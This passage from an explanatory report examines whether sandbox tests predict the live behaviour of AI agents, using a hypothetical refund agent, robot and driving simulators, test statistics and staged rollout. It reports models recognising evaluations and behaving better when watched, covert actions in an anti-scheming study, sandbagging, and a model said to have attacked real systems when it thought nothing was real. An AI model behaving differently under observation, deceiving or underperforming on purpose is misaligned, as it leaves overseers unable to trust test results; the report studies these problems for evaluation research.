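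## Whether behaviour in the sandbox predicts behaviour outside

Sealing a sandbox is the main remedy for these incidents, but each real consequence that testers remove may make the test less realistic. Good behaviour in an unrealistic test is weak evidence that the system will behave well in real use.

How well a sandbox predicts live behaviour depends on which parts of the real setting it removes. The refund agent sees only what the payment tool returns, never the shop's bank account, so if the stub's replies match the real service's, the agent has the same information as in live use. Removing real customers makes the prediction less reliable, because people with money at stake argue, exaggerate and give up in ways that a simulated customer may not.

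The refund agent may behave differently outside the sandbox for three reasons. First, the simulated world may be too simple. The courier stub always knows where a parcel is, while the real courier sometimes loses track of one for a week. Second, the simulated users may be too cooperative. They answer every question immediately, while a real customer might reply two days later with a photo of the wrong item. Third, the model may recognise the test, a problem that more realistic courier data would not fix. If every order in the sandbox dates from the same afternoon, the agent may infer that it is being tested and take more care than usual.

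### Paired tests of robots

Roboticists can run the same task in a simulator and on a real machine, so the first gap is fairly easy to measure. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks that copy real ones such as picking up a can or opening a drawer. The researchers built it and used it to compare policies, which are programs that turn camera images and an instruction into movements.

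To match the real robot's movements, the researchers replayed its recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the simulated joints until the arm followed nearly the same path. To match the images, they put a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm. They simplified other properties, such as friction and weight distribution.

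On one robot's tasks, the correlation between simulated and real success rates averaged 0.924, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. A common shortcut, checking how closely a policy imitates recorded movements, reached only 0.308. They also wanted to know whether the simulator put the policies in the right order, and how much any mistake mattered. For two policies i and j with real success rates Rᵢ and Rⱼ, they defined a rank violation:

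V(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator reverses their order, and 0 otherwise

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is the average of each policy's largest violation. Suppose three versions of the refund agent handle 95%, 93% and 60% of real requests correctly. If the sandbox swaps the first two in its ranking, the MMRV is (0.02 + 0.02 + 0) / 3, or about 0.013, and the shop loses little by choosing the wrong one. If it swaps the last two, the MMRV is 0.22. SIMPLER's average MMRV was 0.056.

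If a sandbox ranks versions of an AI system in the same order as the real world does, a developer can use it to choose between them, but not to learn how often the chosen version will fail. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that policies scored slightly higher in its simulator than in reality, although the policies that did better in the simulator generally did better in reality too. A shop could use such a sandbox to pick a version of its refund agent, but not to estimate how much wrong refunds will cost.

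A more demanding check is to make a prediction in simulation and then test it in the real world. In SIMPLER, a policy called Octo-Base succeeded in 0% or 29.3% of trials depending on the colouring of the simulated arm, while another policy was less sensitive. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than the other policy's.

The researchers also found that adding realism in parts can backfire. In the drawer tasks, the simulator's ranking error (MMRV) was 0.087 with no visual matching. It rose to 0.142 when they matched the background and the drawer but not the arm, and fell to 0.050 with all three matched. They suspect that the inconsistency itself disrupted the policies, though this experiment tested only three policies. A sandbox with real product photos and obviously invented customers may have a similar problem.

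SIMPLER's good results also did not hold for newer policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five of them in three simulators and on a real robot. SIMPLER's correlation with reality averaged 0.402, and its MMRV was 0.128. The best simulator, REALM, had a correlation of 0.785 and an MMRV of 0.030. The newer policies may not account for the whole drop in SIMPLER's results, because the tasks and the robot differed from those in the original study, and each real-world figure came from only five trials per policy, task and type of change. However, *PolaRiS* (2025) had already noted that SIMPLER does not support policies that use a wrist camera, as most leading ones do. A sandbox that predicted the behaviour of older models well therefore needs to be checked against reality again for newer ones.

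REALM also came closest to reproducing how the policies failed. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects caused the most trouble and rearranged objects came second. The order was the same in REALM, but in another simulator, VLA-Arena, rearranged objects caused the most trouble. For the refund agent, the equivalent check is whether the same kinds of requests trouble it in the sandbox and in real use. If forged receipts cause most of the sandbox failures but gift returns cause most of the real ones, the team will fix the wrong problem, even if the overall success rates match.

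### Driving, and one channel at a time

Self-driving cars have to be tested partly in simulation, because showing on the road alone that a car is as safe as human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared four kinds of test using a small indoor vehicle. In one of these, mixed reality, the real vehicle drives with its real sensors, and software adds simulated features to the sensor data. The vehicle ran either a modular program, with separate parts for detecting obstacles, planning and steering, or an end-to-end program, a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. The table shows how many runs failed.

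| Program and course | Full simulation | Real vehicle, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles near a turn | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, obstacles near a turn | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator missed the modular program's crashes and showed failures of the end-to-end program that never happened in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of error false confidence and the second a false alarm. False confidence is more dangerous, but false alarms lead engineers to look for faults that exist only in the simulator.

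The 2025 experiment also traced one of the errors to its cause, though the number of runs was small. When the researchers gave the modular program the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs in both the simulator and the real world. The real failures had therefore come from perception, which the simulator had made too easy. The simulator also got steering wrong. On left turns, the simulated car's turning radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres, while on right turns the error was only 0.16 metres. The researchers suspect that the simulated car was calibrated on right turns.

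This is why Singh and colleagues want separate validation for each channel that a claim depends on. A realistic image of a robot's hand closing on an object does not show how hard it grips, so contact must be measured separately. So must timing, because a correct movement that comes too late can make a robot unstable. They say SIMPLER provides evidence about how policies rank on ordinary tasks, but leave safe contact with people and resistance to attack to other tests. When they graded families of sandboxes against claims about live use, they rated none "strong" for transfer.

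Of the 235 driving studies in the 2026 survey, 94% reported some form of validation or measurement, but only 61 measured more than one of four things: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. For the refund agent, the channels include the wording of requests, the state of orders, the timing of payments and the replies of customers. A sandbox that matches the payment service's timing may still have unrealistic customers.

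### How often models recognise a test

Unlike a robot arm, a language model may reason about whether its environment is real. Researchers measure test recognition by asking the model whether it is being tested, reading its reasoning, or examining its internal activity.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell tests from real use. It gave them 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, with up to five questions about each. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each developer's family the newest model did best. A 2025 study of 1,000 transcripts found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents.

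How often a model identifies a transcript as a test depends heavily on the question. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5% of the transcripts as tests when asked about the motive behind the request, but more than 89% when asked where the transcript came from. Asking may also make a model suspect a test when it otherwise wouldn't, and nobody has checked whether the models answer honestly. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one on its own.

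A model's written reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, since it can do so without mentioning it. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet discussing evaluations in up to a third of some test runs. Later that year, Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a formal assessment of a newer model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

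The same paper found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activations to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models studied. This method does not rely on what the model writes, but it requires access to the activations, which a business renting a model does not have. The classifier may also detect a difference that the model never uses.

Models occasionally treat real use as a possible test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, in 0.018% of real traffic. In two groups of actual alignment tests, the rates were 1.2% and 26.8% of samples.

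### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without distorting the results if it behaves as it would have anyway. To check this, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is being tested and keep the rest of the test the same.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a rule against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote that they were being tested. Further experiments showed that this belief reduced covert actions, so the researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

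*Value Leakage* (2026) used a simpler method. It measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of a test of the model's behaviour. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models. The paper argues that the models had not already secretly assumed they were being tested, since the note would have made no difference if they had. This is reasonable, although a model that faintly suspected a test could also change its answers when the note confirmed it.

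Other researchers have altered the internal signals that accompany a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to Li and colleagues, several groups, including Anthropic in its system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7, found that this changes safety-relevant behaviour. Such experiments come closest to showing that recognition affects behaviour, though altering the signals might also disturb other parts of the model's thinking.

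Whether a model behaves better or worse in a test than in live use depends on what it thinks it has noticed. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish awareness of a simulation from awareness of an alignment test. A model may behave worse if it thinks nothing is real, as Mythos 5 apparently did when it attacked real systems, and better if it thinks someone is judging its character. Both effects can occur in one batch of runs and cancel out, so the average might look realistic even if the individual runs are not.

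In the simulated tests, every model except GPT-6 Astra wrote more often that the services were real than that they were simulated. Judging by the models' written reasoning, the simulations seemed convincing.

### Making tests harder to recognise

One remedy is to rebuild tests from real usage. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the model's last reply and having a new model write a new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* provides the best evidence for tests of this kind. On two of its three measures, GPT-5.2's reactions to simulated deployments were far closer to its reactions to real traffic than to its reactions to any group of traditional tests. On the third, stated awareness of an alignment test, they were far closer to its reactions to real traffic than to its reactions to alignment tests.

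Tests rebuilt from real records still carry traces of the model that wrote the transcripts. Li and colleagues found that every model they asked rated transcripts from Claude models as more like real use, and that which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Replacing up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. Using real records also raises privacy problems and limits the tests to situations that have already occurred. For example, a shop's mail from last year will contain few attacks designed specifically for AI agents.

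Testers can instead add realistic detail to an invented scenario. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes two ways to do so. In one, the simulator drafts several versions of its next action, a copy of the tested model suggests how to make them more realistic, and the simulator uses the most convincing one. In the other, the tested model runs inside the kind of software that coding agents use in real work. Combining the two methods helped more than using either alone, and compared well with using the extra computing for more test runs. The weakness is that a copy of today's model can point out only the clues it detects, and its successor may detect others.

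Varying one cue at a time can show which details make a model suspect a test. *Propensity Inference* (2026) changed single features of its test environments, such as whether the model faced replacement or whether anyone oversaw its actions, and measured how each change affected the odds that Claude 4.5 models mentioned a test. For the refund agent, the team could first spread the order dates over a year and leave everything else alone, then change the customers' email addresses. This method takes little effort and the results are easy to interpret. But it can miss cues that matter only in combination, and it requires access to the model's reasoning, which many developers hide or summarise.

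The remaining approach is to compare the sandbox with records of real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) used records of UK AISI staff working with Claude Code to distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If a strange request also makes a model suspect a test during real work, the suspicion is part of its normal behaviour and the test is still a fair sample. If the request arouses suspicion only in the sandbox, the sandbox needs fixing. The records have to resemble the intended use, so those from a government research institute would not help much in testing a model meant for a shop.

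A business with its own records should make this comparison first, because it can show whether the other remedies are necessary. A business with no records yet has to start with realistic detail and single cues.

### Whether a sealed test hides abilities

Realism also matters in the dispute over internet access. An agent that fails in a sealed sandbox may lack the ability, or it may only lack a manual it could have quickly looked up online. UK AISI says that many of its evaluations need outside services, for example to test how agents respond to hostile web content or use code repositories. Irregular warns that testing such skills in a sealed sandbox may underestimate the danger. UK AISI also worries about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test, and a bare, sealed environment is easier to recognise as one.

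Testers can selectively give a sealed sandbox access to outside resources. They can copy the documentation into it, provide a stored set of software packages, or allow one outside service through a monitored gateway. Running the same tasks with and without each addition shows how much its absence lowered the model's score. If a model solves 20% of the tasks in the sealed sandbox and 35% with the documentation, 20% was too low an estimate of what an attacker with access to documentation could do.

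Testers cannot supply a sealed sandbox with resources they did not expect the agent to need, so a score from one is best read as a minimum estimate of what the agent could do outside. Internet access can distort scores too, because an agent that recognises a published test may look up the answers.

The dispute does not apply to the refund agent, because it will have no internet access in either the sandbox or live use.

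### Measuring the gap for the refund agent

The shop can use the years of requests its staff have handled to measure its own gap between the agent's behaviour on sandbox requests and on real ones. Suppose the team draws 300 past requests from different months, including January, when customers return gifts. For each one, service staff write a sandbox version with the same problem and correct outcome but an invented customer, order and wording. The agent then handles both the original and the sandbox version.

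Before replaying a real request, the team has to set the simulated clock to the date the customer wrote and restore the order to its state at that time, because the order now shows how the case ended. The records contain personal data, which the shop has kept out of its sandbox so far, so they need a separate copy of the sandbox that few people can open, a contract that lets the model's provider receive them, and a date for deleting them. Past decisions are not always right, so where the agent's answer differs from the recorded one, two members of staff should judge both without knowing which is the agent's.

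The customer's later messages were replies to a person, so if the agent asks a different question from the one that person asked, her recorded answer no longer fits. To avoid this, the team can cut each conversation at several points and have the agent take only the next step, as in the tests that OpenAI's researchers proposed. The team can then use three comparisons to cover the three gaps.

| Gap | Comparison | What a difference suggests |
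|---|---|---|
| Simplified world | The agent's decisions on real requests and on their invented counterparts | The invented orders or wording leave out something that matters |
| Simulated users | Real customers' next messages and those a model writes from the same point | The simulated customers are too patient, clear or honest |
| Test recognition | The invented requests with and without a note saying that this is a test | The agent behaves differently when it believes in a test |

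If a note telling the agent that it is being tested doesn't change its behaviour, the agent may act the same way whether or not it is being tested, or it may have already recognised the test. Asking the model to distinguish real requests from invented ones helps show which explanation is right.

Suppose the first comparison gives these results:

| | Right on the invented request | Wrong on the invented request |
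|---|---|---|
| **Right on the real request** | 270 | 6 |
| **Wrong on the real request** | 18 | 6 |

The agent handled 288 of the invented requests correctly (96%), but 276 of the real ones (92%). The 18 cases of false confidence are worth reading first. If ten of them are gift returns, for example, the team knows to rewrite the gift-return scenarios. It should then measure the gap again with new requests, because it has fitted the sandbox to these 300.

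The pairs can also correct a larger test. If the agent handles 95.5% of 3,000 other invented requests correctly, the team can adjust that figure by the average difference in the pairs:

estimated success on real requests = 95.5% + (92% − 96%) = 91.5%

At 5,000 requests a day, that means about 425 mistakes rather than 225. The correction assumes that the 300 pairs are a fair sample of the same kinds of request. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) similarly combined paired trials of robots with additional simulated ones. With 60 pairs and up to 700 extra simulations, the method needed over 25% fewer real trials for one policy, whose simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72. This reduction is modest, and it shrinks as the simulator gets worse.

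Even a perfect match would not test how customers react. A replay can show that the agent would have refused a refund, but not whether the customer would have accepted the refusal, appealed or disputed the payment with her bank. Shadow mode has the same limit, since nobody receives the agent's answers there either.

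## How many runs are enough, and what they permit one to claim

Suppose the refund agent handles 300 requests in the sandbox without a failure, meaning a refund that breaks the shop's policy. The team counts wrongful refusals and missing dates as separate faults. An agent that makes dozens of wrong refunds a day would quite often produce the same clean result as a perfect agent.

### What a clean result rules out

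If the agent broke policy in 1% of requests, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent requests without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At any higher failure rate, a clean result would be even less likely. The team can therefore use 1% as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with testing control software, gives the general formula for n clean runs:

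upper bound = 1 − δ^(1/n)

Here δ is the accepted chance of error, 0.05 for a 95% bound. For large n, that 95% bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three.

At 5,000 requests a day, a 1% failure rate means 50 wrong refunds a day, which could cost up to $10,000. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 300 clean runs cannot show that. The table's sample sizes come from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026). The times assume 16 runs at a time, each lasting two minutes, and the fees assume the 2024 prices reported for τ-bench.

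| Upper bound | Clean runs needed | Failures it still allows | Running time | Model fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 a day | 40 minutes | $180 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5 a day | 6 hours | $1,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 every two days | 2.6 days | $18,000 |

One failure in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the team would need 473 runs in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%. If the developers repair the agent, the count restarts at zero because the repaired agent is a new version.

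Comparing the failure rates of two versions takes far more runs than putting a bound on the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that a team would need about 3,700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. If the old version failed twice in 300 runs and the new one never did, there would be little reason to call the new one safer.

The team should also count only runs in which the failure could have occurred. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, studied automatic graders, which run tests on an agent's code. They checked whether a grader would reject code it had previously accepted when it ran without internet access. It rejected none of 281 pieces of code, but its set-up was the same both times for 222 of them, so those comparisons could not reveal an effect. They therefore based their bound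 on the other 59. Similarly, if only 40 of the refund agent's 300 runs involve gift returns, the bound for gift returns should be calculated from those 40, which makes it about 7%.

### Why ten repeats are not ten tests

Writing 300 scenarios takes a long time, so the team might write 30 and run each one ten times. The runs will differ in wording, but an agent that misunderstands the rule on gift returns will probably fail many of the ten gift-return runs, and one that understands it will probably pass them all. Ten runs of one scenario therefore provide less evidence than one run each of ten different scenarios.

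The within-scenario correlation, ρ (rho), measures how alike the repeats are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always agree. With m runs per scenario, the design effect shows how much the repetition reduces the evidence:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the shop assumes a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 300 runs then count as about 81 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 3.7%.

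| Assumed correlation | Independent runs that 300 count as | Upper bound | Failures a day it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% | 95 |
| 0.3 | 81 | 3.7% | 185 |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 475 |

Kaur warns that dividing by the design effect is only a rough method and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each scenario have its own failure rate. For this test, with a correlation of 0.3, the model gives a bound of about 2.3%, which is lower than 3.7% but still more than twice the bound for independent runs.

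The team cannot estimate the correlation from a test in which every run passes. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) computes it for repeated agent runs as the variance between groups of runs divided by the total variance. With no failures, both variances are zero and the ratio is undefined. The 0.3 is therefore an assumption. The team could borrow a value from an earlier version that did fail, or from a more common fault such as missing dates, but wrongful refunds may cluster differently.

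Published design effects need converting first because they depend on the number of answers per prompt. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of the people that language models name in their answers, found a design effect of 3.83 in one comparison. That is close to 3.7, but the study had 20 answers to each prompt, so its correlation was only about 0.15. The same correlation in the refund test would give a design effect of 2.35. Since nobody knows the right correlation for the refund test, the shop should publish the bound for several values.

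Ding and colleagues similarly used 59 pieces of code from 25 tasks. If each piece of code is independent, the upper bound on the rejection rate is 4.95%. If only the tasks are independent, the upper bound on the share of tasks with a rejection is 11.29%. Neither bound rules out the 3% rate they set out to test.

Repeating the same scenarios soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.3, the 30 scenarios can never count as more than 100 independent runs (30 / 0.3), no matter how often the shop repeats them. New scenarios add more if they are really new. If a program produces 300 scenarios by putting different products into 30 templates, the team should treat each template as one group.

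Repeated runs help find faults that appear only sometimes. If the agent fails a scenario one time in ten, a single run has a 10% chance of showing the fault and ten runs have a 65% chance. Seah, Zheng and colleagues report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (July 2025) that on 45 of 79 hacking tasks, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. The uncertainty about success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. A sensible plan for the refund agent is to run most scenarios once and the riskiest about five times.

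Developers' published results often mix up these units. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports of zero or nearly zero successes in developers' safety tests. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Neither figure can be used directly in a formula that assumes independent runs. A reported "0%" may not mean zero, because one failure in 300 also rounds to 0%.

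### Why a search for failures gives no rate

Suppose a tester tries 40 ways to get an undeserved refund, and the last one, a forged delivery note, works. The agent's failure rate is not one in 40, because ordinary customers don't write like red teamers, and a fraudster who has heard of the trick will go straight to it.

Kaur also argues that the 40 attempts amount to a single trial, because the tester used each answer to plan the next attempt. A second trial would need another tester who starts from the beginning without seeing the first tester's notes.

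If the tester finds nothing, how much that shows depends on how good the search was. The shop can measure this by planting a fault in a copy of the agent, for example deleting the rule on gift returns from its instructions. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a search finds a failure 90% of the time if the system is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is acceptable. Finding nothing is then nine times as likely with an acceptable system as with an unsafe one. If the search also found a failure in 85% of acceptable systems, finding nothing would be only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable system, which is weak evidence that the system is acceptable.

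To estimate the rate of a discovered failure, the team needs to know how often the trick works and how often people will try it. It can measure the first by running a fresh sample of similar cases. If the forged note succeeds in 60% of them and one request in 2,000 contains such a note, the shop should expect 1.5 wrong refunds a day. This estimate will be out of date as soon as someone posts the trick online.

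### Rules, people and model judges

These calculations assume that the team can tell failures from successes. Software that applies fixed rules should check the money, because it can quickly compare every refund with the sum owed. But a rule can reject a good result that its author did not expect. Ding and colleagues found that a grader rejected six of 15 deliberately chosen pieces of correct code because it stored only the software packages needed by the reference solution. All six passed once the grader had the packages they needed. Similarly, a rule that expects a $60 refund for a cracked kettle would fail an agent that sent a new lid at the customer's request.

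The team should score safety separately from success, whatever scoring method it uses. In *ShellBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday tasks, 26,151 of 53,100 runs met every criterion for correct work, but about 10% of those failed a safety criterion. Some of the other safety failures probably had little to do with dangerous behaviour. For 170 of the 362 safety criteria, the only runs that failed had left no files.

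People are better at judging emails. A service employee can tell from context whether "we'll sort this out for you" promises a refund. But at five minutes per transcript, reviewing 300 runs would take 25 hours, and reviewing 30,000 would take more than a year of full-time work. Many teams therefore use a second language model as the judge.

Seah and colleagues tested models as judges in a joint exercise of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes and offices. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents with simulated tools and faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, some hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page, and others were harmless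 but easy to handle unsafely. Two other models and human annotators judged whether each run passed or failed.

The larger agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. These rates measure more than safety, because an agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or misusing a tool. Each agent was run only once in each language, and a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks, so the results don't support a ranking of the languages.

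The findings about the judges are more useful to the shop. One judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter than the annotators. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In another, a judge noted that the agent had started a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal.

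The human verdicts were not always reliable either. Annotators disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on such cases before scoring starts. They also had to rewrite their instructions to the judges, which at first described only failures. The French team suggested not asking a judge to work out whether a task was malicious, since the testers already knew.

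The shop should check its judge before relying on it. A random sample of 100 runs may contain no failures, and a judge that passed everything would then agree perfectly with the staff. A better check uses, say, 60 transcripts with planted failures and 60 without. Staff label them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the team counts missed failures separately from false alarms. The set should include every language that customers use. Even if the judge catches all 60 failures, by the rule of three, it could still miss up to 5% of failures. AISI has published a statistical framework for assessing model judges.

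If the judge misses 30% of failures, the bound of 1% applies only to the failures it detects, and the bound on all failures is about 1.4% (1% / 0.7). Asking the same judge several times may not help much. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to repeated verdicts from one model. Five verdicts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

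The team also needs a rule for runs that crash. *ThunderSync* (2026) allows testers to repeat a run only if a fault in the test equipment spoiled it, and counts the agent's own mistakes and refusals as failures. When the cause is unclear, the team can report the result both with the crashed runs left out and with them counted as failures. If six of the 300 runs crashed and the rest were clean, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1% if the team left out the six and about 3.9% if it counted them as failures.

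### A claim is as strong as its weakest support

A claim about live use needs more than a large number of clean runs. Under the weakest-link rule of Singh and colleagues, a claim can be graded no higher than the weakest of its necessary supports. "Strong" evidence requires documented measurements that a reviewer can inspect, "moderate" evidence is plausible but not fully validated, and "weak" evidence is partial or indirect. Evidence counts as absent if nobody can tell how good it is.

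High scores in WebArena and ToolSandbox don't support a claim about real accounts, as the grades that Singh and colleagues give to these tests show. If testers keep complete records of a fixed set of tasks, they have strong evidence of what the agent did and can repeat the test. The evidence is weak on hostile instructions, if the tests leave them out, and on actions that nobody can undo. There is no evidence that permission controls would contain the agent, so the claim's grade is "absent".

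The table applies the rule to the claim that the refund agent is safe to use with real money. The grades are illustrative.

| Necessary evidence | What the shop has | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Records of behaviour | Complete transcripts and ledger | Strong |
| Scoring | Rules for sums, and a model judge that staff have checked | Moderate |
| Similarity to live requests | 300 pairs of real and invented requests | Moderate |
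| Number of runs | 300 clean runs of 30 scenarios | Weak |
| Resistance to attack | Dozens of hostile emails, but no hostile delivery notes | Weak |
| Limits on real payments | A stub that refuses refunds above $200, but no test of the real payment service | Absent |

The claim's grade is "absent", and another 30,000 runs in the sandbox would not change it. The quickest improvement would be to request a $201 refund in the payment company's test mode and confirm that the service rejects it. The team should also check that its stop switch can revoke a payment key there. The shop would then have to improve the two remaining weak supports before it could claim more. Until then, it can make the narrower claim that this version broke no refund rule in 300 simulated runs. That claim depends only on the records and the scoring, so its grade is "moderate".

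The rule is useful for choosing what to test next, but the grades only give an order. They don't measure how far "weak" is below "moderate", and a claim with one weak support gets the same grade as a claim with five weak supports. Since the grade is not a probability, the shop cannot tell from it whether to expect five wrong refunds a day or 500.

The result also depends on who does the grading. Another team might call 300 pairs of requests weak evidence, or think the list should include the agent's behaviour in languages other than English. Two people, at least one from outside the project, should therefore make and grade the list separately, and the shop should publish any disagreement.

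Taking the lowest grade can also hide a shared weakness. The shop's scoring and its comparison of real and invented requests both rely on the ledger. If the ledger is wrong, both fail at once, even though each looked acceptable on its own.

Statistical bounds have a different weakness. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that for agents they hold only under assumptions that audits do not test. The shop should report its grades alongside its bound, because the grades show how far to trust the bound. Neither settles whether to launch, since weak evidence may be enough for a small trial with capped losses but not for giving the agent all 5,000 requests.

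### Records that let someone else check the result

A reviewer who was not present can judge the claim only from the records the team kept. Singh and colleagues divide the necessary records into six classes. The table shows these classes for the refund agent.

| Record | What the shop keeps | What a reviewer could not settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Every scenario, with its random seed and simulated date | Whether the runs included gift returns |
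| Platform | Versions of the model, instructions, scaffold, harness and stubs | Whether a software change caused an apparent improvement |
| Execution | Transcripts, tool calls, the ledger and any stops | What led to a wrong refund |
| Correct answers | The sum owed in each case, and who decided it | Whether the scoring was right |
| Faults and attacks | Every hostile message and planted timeout | Whether the attacks were serious |
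| Decisions | The approved plan, exceptions and the final claim | Whether the claim grew after the results came in |

If another firm runs the tests, the shop depends on that firm's records. SC Media's commentary recommends a dated record for each run that includes the network access the run actually had and whether other customers shared the equipment. It also suggests a contract term that lets a customer ask which of its past runs used a configuration that later proved faulty. That term helps little if the firm has already deleted its logs, so the contract should also set how long the firm must keep them.

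Even when nobody has attacked the agent, an edited log could make weak evidence look strong and lead to a launch that the real results would not justify. The harness can make such edits detectable by computing a digital fingerprint of each file as soon as a run ends and storing the fingerprint where the test team cannot change it. Fingerprints don't reveal missing files, so the team should also number all the runs before the test begins and account for every number afterwards, including crashes and repeats. Ding and colleagues fixed their plans, code and inputs in a dated public record before they collected their main data, which made it harder to change the question later.

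The shop can test its records by asking someone outside the team to pick five runs at random. For each run, this person should be able to find out from the records what the customer asked for, which version of the agent answered, how much the shop owed and how much the agent paid. If they have to ask the developers, the team should add the missing information to the records before the next batch.

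## Moving from the sandbox to live use

The shop's evidence may justify a small trial of its refund agent, but not a full launch. The shop can move from the trial to a full launch in six steps, each adding one more real element. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar path for software that controls systems such as computer networks, and allows full deployment only after the team has tested its monitoring and its method for returning to the old system. The thresholds in the table are illustrative.

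| Step | What becomes real | New risk | Entry test | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox tests on every change | The version intended for release | The team tunes the agent to its own scenarios | The sandbox passes its checks | The agent makes a wrong refund or a forbidden attempt |
| Replay of past cases | Old requests and orders | Exposure of personal data | No wrong refunds in the sandbox | The agent does much worse than on invented requests |
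| Shadow mode | Today's requests and order records | A tool reaches the live payment service | Few errors on replay, all of them explained | Any action has an outside effect |
| Action with human approval | Emails, refunds and customers' replies | Staff approve without reading | A week of shadow mode with no new kind of wrong refund | Staff approve planted errors |
| A small share of live cases | The agent's own authority | Wrong refunds that nobody notices in time | No wrong sums in the last 500 proposals; a successful stop drill | The agent makes a serious error, or the monitor fails |
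| Full use | The full volume | One fault affects every customer | 60 days at 1% without a serious error, then larger shares | Errors or complaints pass a limit set beforehand |

Teams often neglect the last column. According to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, reviews of medical AI widely recommend monitoring but rarely specify which result should trigger action. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls for an explicit stop condition and a named authority who can stop the trial. The shop should settle both before each step, as it did for its sandbox tests.

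### Testing every change and replaying old cases

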